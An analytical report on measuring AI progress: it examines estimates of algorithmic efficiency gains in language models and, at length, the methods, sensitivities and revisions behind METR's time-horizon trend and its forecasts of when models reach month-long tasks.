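Training conditions also changed along this series. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, while most later ones trained on large collections of web pages. Recurrent models often predicted whole words, and later models predict fragments of words. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which that change alone cut an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the switch could look like three years of progress. But they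 found little effect on the overall rate, with a halving time of 8.0 months after allowing for vocabulary size.

The data do not show clearly whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year in which the transformer appeared. They also refitted the model to recurrent networks and other non-transformers alone. The central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval, from −30.6 to 34.8 months, was too wide to show whether those models were improving at all.

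### Gains that grow with computation

The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computation for small and large models. To estimate the transformer's share, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers a transformer's error by a fixed percentage. They estimated that switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in computation (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all the gains since 2014 on a logarithmic scale.

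The scale-dependent saving that Gundlach and colleagues found points to a much larger share. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and measured how quickly each architecture's error fell as training computation C increased. After they subtracted the error that no model could remove, the remaining error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the transformer's saving nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. The saving was about 77-fold at 2017 computation levels, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at 2023 levels.

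Four refinements to the transformer since 2017, including new ways of encoding word order and normalising signals, saved much less. Together they made training only 1.33 times more efficient, and the saving was about the same for small and large models. Multiplying the four separate savings would have given 3.55, so analysts who multiply published gains from individual inventions can overstate their combined effect.

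Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of about 3,360-fold by 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier paper. They attribute 72% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Much of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in very large training runs. For small models, they estimate that better methods saved only about 20-fold in total, less than hardware improvements did.

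These totals are very sensitive to the measured exponents, which come from models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals between 485-fold and nearly 36,000-fold, a range that includes the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more careful tuning might improve the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but little time on LSTMs.

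Even so, the growing advantage undermines the idea of a single average rate across the change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each new model uses more computation and the transformer's advantage grows with it. But the same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

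The published perplexity results are not enough to show which description is better. Ho and colleagues tested a version of their formula that gave transformers and other models different scaling exponents, and it predicted held-out results almost as well as their preferred version.

The choice between the two versions matters for forecasts. Following Hernandez and Brown, Ho and colleagues multiplied the 22,000-fold saving by a roughly million-fold increase in physical computation to get a 22-billion-fold increase in "effective compute". A forecaster who extends both trends separately assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate even if spending on computation slowed. But if most of the saving came from the transformer's growing advantage, slower growth in computation would slow both trends. The eight-month halving time would also be a poor guide to how fast developers are improving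 transformers.

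## METR's time horizon series from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which lets a single series run from GPT-2 to the agents of 2025. Question-answering tests can't cover that range because they saturate, and perplexity can't because it misses most of what post-training adds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249).

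METR's trend line runs from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and METR ran as an agent. No ordinary test suits both models, so the trend depends on how long people took to complete the tasks and on several decisions about how to include the oldest models.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues combined three suites, with 170 tasks in total.

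| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | Example | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) | METR employees |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) | Contractors for 76 tasks, researchers' estimates for 21 |
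| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model-training script run faster without changing what it does | Fixed at 8 hours |

The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. METR paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of an HCAST or SWAA task is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts.

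Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to a model, such as a contractor lacking the right expertise or giving up for better-paid work. Leaving them out makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed more time often gave up. Kwa and colleagues concluded that they may be underestimating the models' abilities and rate of improvement. When they applied their method to the contractors, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task, they got a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which they considered artificially low.

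A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can do, and agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From success rates to a doubling time

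METR ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a model had to reach the human level to succeed. On RE-Bench, that level was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. The formula has the same form as the curve that links benchmarks, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from people and not from the models' own scores, the fit needs only two numbers per model, and adding or removing one model does not change another's horizon.

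Similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, form families. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps large families from dominating the result.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies that β is about 1. On the fitted curve, its chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

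These probabilities are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for a model. METR's page of measurements gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, Kwa and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression of ln h on release date for 11 frontier models. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. For the confidence interval, they resampled task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The errors in individual horizons are large, but they tend to move together because a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They were therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

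METR chose an exponential curve because it explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. It did not fit more flexible curves because 11 data points are too few to estimate many parameters.

### How the early models joined the line

METR's first version of the chart had no model older than GPT-4. *Notes on the long tasks METR paper*, a post by a contributor to HCAST, describes an early graph that used only HCAST tasks and covered models released within six months of each other. Extrapolating that graph by 12 months gave a 50% time horizon anywhere between 30 minutes and two years. METR needed older models to narrow that range, but they failed almost every HCAST task.

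METR wrote the SWAA tasks to give GPT-2 and GPT-3 something they could do. Each task is a single step in a programmer's work, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password, completing one word of code or deciding which team should handle an alert. METR wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. It therefore did not select individual tasks by how models did on them, although it designed the suite as a whole to suit these two early models.

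Kwa and colleagues made three further decisions to include the early models.

GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's agent scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without running it. METR argued that this was reasonable because the much more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on those tasks, and found that leaving the zeros out made a negligible difference.

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. For GPT-3, it used davinci-002 and plotted it at May 2020. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year later. For GPT-3.5, METR used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and plotted it at March 2022, the release date of text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* notice describes this substitute as "trained similarly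 to text-davinci-003", a model released after text-davinci-002.

Kwa and colleagues wrote that OpenAI advertises the substitutes as equivalent in performance. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the early points are too high and the fitted line is slightly too flat, so the true doubling time is a little shorter than 212 days.

On SWAA, models answered a simple prompt that included a few examples, while on HCAST and RE-Bench they worked as agents that could run commands and write code over many steps. Most agents used the same basic scaffold, but o1-preview and o1 had trouble using tools in it, so METR gave them different scaffolds. At each step, o1's scaffold generated six possible actions and ran the one o1 rated highest.

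The average success rates in the table come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper. The horizons of the first three models come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a page that reproduces METR's data, and the other horizons come from the original paper.

| Model tested | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) | 2.4 seconds |
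| davinci-002, for GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% | 2% | 8.6 minutes |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% | 59 minutes |

SWAA separates the first three models and then saturates, while HCAST begins to separate models only with GPT-4. No model has a middling score on both suites, so there is almost no basis for linking them through shared models, as Epoch AI links benchmarks. The only strong link between the two halves of the series is the time humans take to complete the tasks.

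GPT-3.5 is the clearest example of this difficulty. Most SWAA tasks take people between 2 and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 completed nearly all the SWAA tasks and almost none of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon lies somewhere between those two ranges, and the 36-second estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

Kwa and colleagues also reported a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary between the two suites, with models doing better on the SWAA side than the fitted curves predict. They did not separate the possible causes. At that boundary, the tasks change from single-step to multi-step and the testing method from a simple prompt to an agent scaffold.

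How people were timed also changes at the same boundary. On SWAA, METR employees timed themselves with a web app that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it at the answer. HCAST times include time spent reading the instructions. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

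A mismatch between HCAST's and SWAA's timing methods would have a limited effect on the long trend. The time horizon rose from 2.4 seconds to 59 minutes in 72 months, which is about 10.5 doublings, or one every 6.8 months. If HCAST's times were twice as long as SWAA's method would have recorded, there would be one fewer doubling and the doubling time would be 7.6 months. An error of the same size in the other direction would make it 6.2 months.

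*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's later, larger set of 228 tasks and found another irregularity besides the step at one minute. In that set, human time predicts difficulty for AI systems well overall, but the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Half a second or three seconds

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, defended the early part of the trend line in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa conceded that SWAA is lower quality than some easy tests outside software, such as GSM8K's school word problems, and that the error bars would be very wide without it. But Kwa argued that whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds does not matter for the result, because the slope is "pretty similar" either way.

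A calculation using the two ends of the line tests this. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 59 minutes, came out 72 months later. The table gives the doubling time for three values of GPT-2's horizon. Its last column extends each rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a horizon of 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of human work.

| Horizon assumed for GPT-2 | Doublings to 59 minutes | Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon |
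|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 12.8 | 5.6 months | August 2028 |
| 2 seconds | 10.8 | 6.7 months | April 2029 |
| 3 seconds | 10.2 | 7.1 months | July 2029 |

A sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon changes the doubling time by about a quarter and the forecast by 11 months. The regression is less sensitive because the nine models in between also constrain the slope. Kwa's remark is right about the broad conclusion, since all three figures mean that the horizon has doubled roughly twice a year. It is less reliable for detecting a modest change of pace. A later doubling time of five months would look like no change if the trend up to 2025 was 5.6 months, but like an acceleration if it was 7.1 months.

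GPT-2's real horizon could well be shorter than the published one, because METR's formula does not account for guessing. Three of SWAA's five task families are multiple choice, and guessing alone gives a 25% chance of success on some tasks. Correcting for this would lower GPT-2's horizon and therefore shorten the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues noted that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and judged that it does not meaningfully change the results.

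### Other dates, models and tasks

The best check on SWAA is to fit the trend without it. Using only HCAST, RE-Bench and models from 2023 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. Extended backwards, this trend also agreed well with the horizons of the older models, which were left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the early models do not distort the long-run slope by much, though it is weakened by wide error bars, because the fit includes only two models from 2023.

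Restricting the same data to models from 2024 gave a doubling time of about three months. Moving the start date by a year changed the doubling time much more than removing the three oldest models and a suite of tasks did.

The later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the gap between the doubling-time estimates widened. Kwa and colleagues now found a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period and 172 days for 2023 to 2025 without SWAA, a difference they still considered within the margin of error. For 2024 models on all three suites, the estimate rose from 104 days in the original paper to 143 in the later version. That estimate changed too much between versions to settle whether progress sped up in 2024, and the dispute has since come to involve other data.

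METR said in its summary of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that the results were not especially sensitive to which tasks or models it included. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) provides an unplanned test of this claim for models, because it fits a trend only to those in METR's data whose names contain "gpt". This rule keeps 10 of 32 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It excludes all of Anthropic's and Google's models, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, but keeps gpt-oss-120b, a less capable model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

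For the GPT series, the 80% horizon doubled about every 7 months, compared with 6.8 months for all 32 models (interval 6.0 to 7.8). Using only one developer's models made almost no difference to the long-run slope, mainly because both sets begin with the same model in 2019 and end with the same model in November 2025. The choice would matter more for a question about 2024, because the GPT series has no point between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, when the reasoning models METR tested rose above the long-run line.

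O'Neill and colleagues also treated the ratio of two time horizons as a ratio of capability, and projected that AI systems would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The data do not support that interpretation. Kwa points out in the January 2026 METR note that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate.

In METR's original paper, 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, nearly the same rate as 50% horizons. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so their similar growth adds less support than it seems to. Kwa acknowledges that they are not fully independent.

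Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to published results on SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had sorted the tasks by estimated repair time. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

The discrepancy comes largely from the weaker models. On METR's tasks, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for o1, a sixfold increase. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 50 seconds to 51 minutes, a 62-fold increase.

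Kwa and colleagues doubted the time estimates, which assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors come to a task with no background. When contractors tried four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, within the estimate. Estimates that are too short only for easy tasks lower the horizons of weak models and leave those of strong models roughly unchanged, which steepens the line.

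In the January 2026 note, Kwa argued that even timing errors that vary with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That holds for the six-year trend, but the SWE-bench result shows that such errors can matter a great deal over a single year, when the models cover a much narrower range.

If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the trend line would move up or down but keep its slope. METR checked the human times on a few real problems from its own software, which its staff solved 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. Model results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a horizon based on experienced staff's times would be much shorter. If staff were faster by the same ratio on tasks of every length, the line would reach each milestone 16 to 29 months later.

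Kwa and colleagues also checked whether models were improving only on tidy tasks. They rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as unclear scoring criteria or a changing environment. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 points since January 2023 in both the messier and the less messy half. The check covers only the cleaner part of the range, because no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

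The scoring method also affects the newest models most. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of counting each run as a success or failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the horizon, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than matching people half the time. Partial credit would probably also overstate the slope, since longer tasks tend to have graded scores.

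### The forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time human work. They chose this threshold partly because new employees often become useful after about a month. A system with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as a new employee does.

On the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. On the 2024 and 2025 trend, they put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in this faster trend, which rested on six models. After adding o3 to the data, they moved the long-run central estimate to mid-2029, and the faster trend gave dates in 2027 or even late 2026.

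The choice between trends affects the forecast far more than any of the decisions about the early models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 7.4 doublings away from a one-month horizon. Models would reach that horizon in June 2029 at 212 days per doubling, or in April 2027 at 104 days. Kwa and colleagues made the same point with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Halving that horizon would delay the one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

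The intervals describe noise in the tasks, the runs, the human completion times and the choice of models. They are conditional on the past trend continuing and on results from these tasks carrying over to real work, and Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to those two assumptions. The researchers expected training models to act as agents to speed up the trend if it had any lasting effect, though they thought the gains of 2024 might be a one-time boost. Limits on computation could slow the trend. They thought AI systems would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time until horizons reached one month.

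The longest task in the suite takes people about 30 hours, and the forecast extends to tasks more than five times as long. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve working with other people. Kwa wrote in the METR note that the suite does not represent a well-defined kind of task, and that different reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

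## How new task suites and fitting methods changed METR's curve

Most of the tasks behind METR's original curve took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the suite was running short of tasks longer than two hours for testing future models. METR has extended the suite twice, with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and the TH2 tasks in November 2026. The estimated doubling time was shorter after each extension.

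### Time Horizon 1.1

Time Horizon 1.1 uses the same method as the original series, which METR now labels Time Horizon 1.0. METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and changed the software that runs the tests. The table gives the net change in each part of the suite, using the task counts in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
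| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Earliest model tested | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, rose only 11% on the new suite. That is small compared with its 95% confidence interval on the old suite, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The doubling time, however, fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Over the roughly 32 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the old doubling time gives 63-fold growth and the new one about 185-fold. Opus 4.5 accounts for little of that difference, so the new suite must also have lowered the horizons of the 2023 models, raised those of other 2025 models, or both.

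### The join at 2023

METR did not re-run the models from before 2023. A trend line from GPT-2 to the 2026 models therefore combines old estimates for the first three models with new estimates for the rest.

A re-run would probably have changed GPT-2's horizon very little, since the zeros assumed for it on the old suite's longer tasks already had almost no effect. The risk comes from the models on the other side of the join, because a new suite can change their horizons by different amounts.

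Suppose the old suite is accurate and the new one misjudges some models. The table shows time horizons in minutes for five invented models, one per year. Testers following METR's approach use the old suite for the first two models and the new suite for the other three.

| Release year | Steady progress, true | Steady progress, measured | Accelerating progress, true | Accelerating progress, measured |
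|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (old suite) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 (old suite) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 (new suite) | 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 2024 (new suite) | 64 | 45 | 128 | 128 |
| 2025 (new suite) | 256 | 256 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Doubling time from 2023 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 4 months | 6 months |

If progress is steady, the new suite underestimates the 2023 model and adds a false bend to the curve. If progress is accelerating, it overestimates the 2023 model and underestimates the 2025 one, so the measured doubling time stays at six months and doesn't show the acceleration.

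Testing the same models on both suites exposes errors of this kind, and METR has results on both for models from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, equivalent to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth in horizons per year. Because the period is the same, the difference comes from the tasks and the testing software, not from newer models. Comparing the 131 days with the original paper's 212 days, or 3.3-fold growth per year, means comparing two periods as well as two suites.

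The results do not show which suite is more accurate. The new one has more tasks, which reduces noise. But Kwa wrote in the January note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years, and conceded that this could bias the selection. Such tasks would make current models look weaker than they would on typical tasks of the same length. If later models no longer share those weaknesses, the measured trend is too steep.

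### Saturation above 16 hours

METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 already described the larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its measurements page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it has little to measure such models against. When the fitted curve's steepness β is 1, a model with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). A model with a 16-hour horizon would then solve 67% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 30-hour tasks, while a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 80% and 52%. On ten eight-hour tasks, the second model would solve about one more than the first, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

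Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Five weeks later, the interval for Opus 4.6 included that value, but it also extended down almost to the roughly five hours METR had measured for Opus 4.5.

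The series also developed more gaps. The measurements page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. It asks readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, but anyone who draws a trend line through frontier models treats it as one.

### The TH2 tasks

METR released results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time across Time Horizon 1.1 and TH2 at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also covers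 work that requires judgement, on which models did worse.

The doubling time on Time Horizon 1.1 alone was 4.3 months when METR introduced it. The fall to 3.6 months could reflect faster progress by 2026 models, a difference between the two suites, or both, because the newest models and the longest tasks were introduced at the same time. A line from GPT-2 to late 2026 now has two joins. The reliability of the second depends on the results of models that both suites can measure. The best candidates have horizons of several hours, because they can solve some very long tasks but are still well below the 16-hour limit.

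Press accounts already confuse the versions of METR's curve. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the 2025 paper gave seven months, and only the later task suite gives about four.

### The regularisation error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. The method should have picked the horizon h and steepness β that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but METR's code also applied a penalty equal to β². This kind of penalty, known as regularisation, is meant to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR kept the penalty in its code but multiplied the weight on the data by 10,000, so it no longer has any practical effect.

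A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and a weak one solves 20%. If the slope β is 1, the strong model's 50% horizon is 8 hours and the weak model's is 30 minutes. If β is 0.8 and their scores on two-hour tasks stay the same, the horizons are 11.3 hours and 21 minutes. The strong model is then five doublings ahead instead of four. If the models came out two years apart, the doubling time would drop from 6 months to 4.8 without any change in the two-hour results.

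METR's error was milder. Correcting it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to about 137 days, calculated from the two ends of the trend line. Both the 165-day and the 131-day figures predate the correction. METR keeps the Time Horizon 1.0 estimates as the original paper's methods produced them, so the horizons of GPT-2 and its successors probably still include the penalty and are slightly too short.

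### The shape of the success curve

METR also tested whether the logistic curve distorts the results. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. The fitting procedure penalizes a failure on a task with 99.9% predicted success about ten times as heavily as a failure on a task with 50% predicted success. It reduces this penalty by making the curve shallower, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

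When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The same change made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models, because more tasks near and beyond their horizons constrain the fitted curve.

METR then fitted alternatives, including one that caps success at 99.5%, one that gives all models the same steepness, and several that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

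To see which curve predicted best, METR left out one task family at a time and forecast the results on it. The logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best on both of METR's error measures, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model mostly adds noise. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours. Several others, including METR's standard curve, were almost as accurate, so the data are only weak grounds for choosing between 8 hours and 12.

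*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of trend to the models' horizons in the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that all four fit equally well but give different forecasts. The analysis also concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. However, the alternative methods METR tried mostly made these horizons longer. The dispute affects estimates of what models can do reliably today more than it affects the trend, because the analysis treats the error as a shift in level that moves forecasts by no more than about a year.

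### Five public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a developer could in principle have trained on them. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at such work. METR therefore regards the scores as legitimate and the fall as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the result.

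Such choices affect strong models more because the suite has few tasks near their horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon has many tasks on both sides of that length, so leaving out five of them barely moves the point where its curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the suite, where the result depends largely on the few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. Since the strongest models are also the newest, an error that affects only them changes the slope of the trend line instead of raising or lowering the whole line.

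The size of the tilt depends on the length of the trend. Opus 4.6's private-task result removes about three quarters of a doubling from the newest end of the line. These doubling times use only the first and last model in each period:

| Period | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | Opus 4.6 at 7.2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 (84 months) | 5.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (2.5 months) | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |

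The second row assumes that Opus 4.5 stays at about five hours when METR leaves out the public tasks. A fitted regression would move less than these figures because it also depends on the other models. Even so, the change could undermine a claim that progress sped up over a few months, though a claim about the long-run rate would easily hold.

### How long the tasks take people

METR's calculations treat the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. In the March note, METR estimated the noise in these times by comparing successful human attempts at the same task with each other and with the researchers' earlier guesses. About 80% of attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

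Because the recorded task times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have had good luck than bad. If the longest tasks are really shorter than recorded, the strongest models' estimated horizons are too long.

METR tried two corrections. The first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second added extra random noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third and made no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5. The next table shows the results for Opus 4.6 in hours, with the uncorrected horizons calculated from the corrected horizons and percentage changes that METR published.

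| Success curve | Uncorrected | Noise-corrected | Noise-corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness (METR's standard) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% success | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common steepness | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The four curves agree much better after the correction, which suggests noise in the human times explains part of their disagreement. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. In its simulations, adding as much noise as the data contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions, most of which leave the horizons inside the published intervals.

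Other conventions would raise the horizons. Kwa noted in January that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would increase the averages by about 25%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimates how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. It recalculates the horizons to account for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had guessed because nobody succeeded. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The confidence intervals widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

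The doubling time is stable partly because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests a bias that could change it, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger contractors. The published data cannot test this. If it happened, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. For example, if the stronger contractors were 1.5 times faster and worked only on tasks near the newest models' horizons, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 122 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

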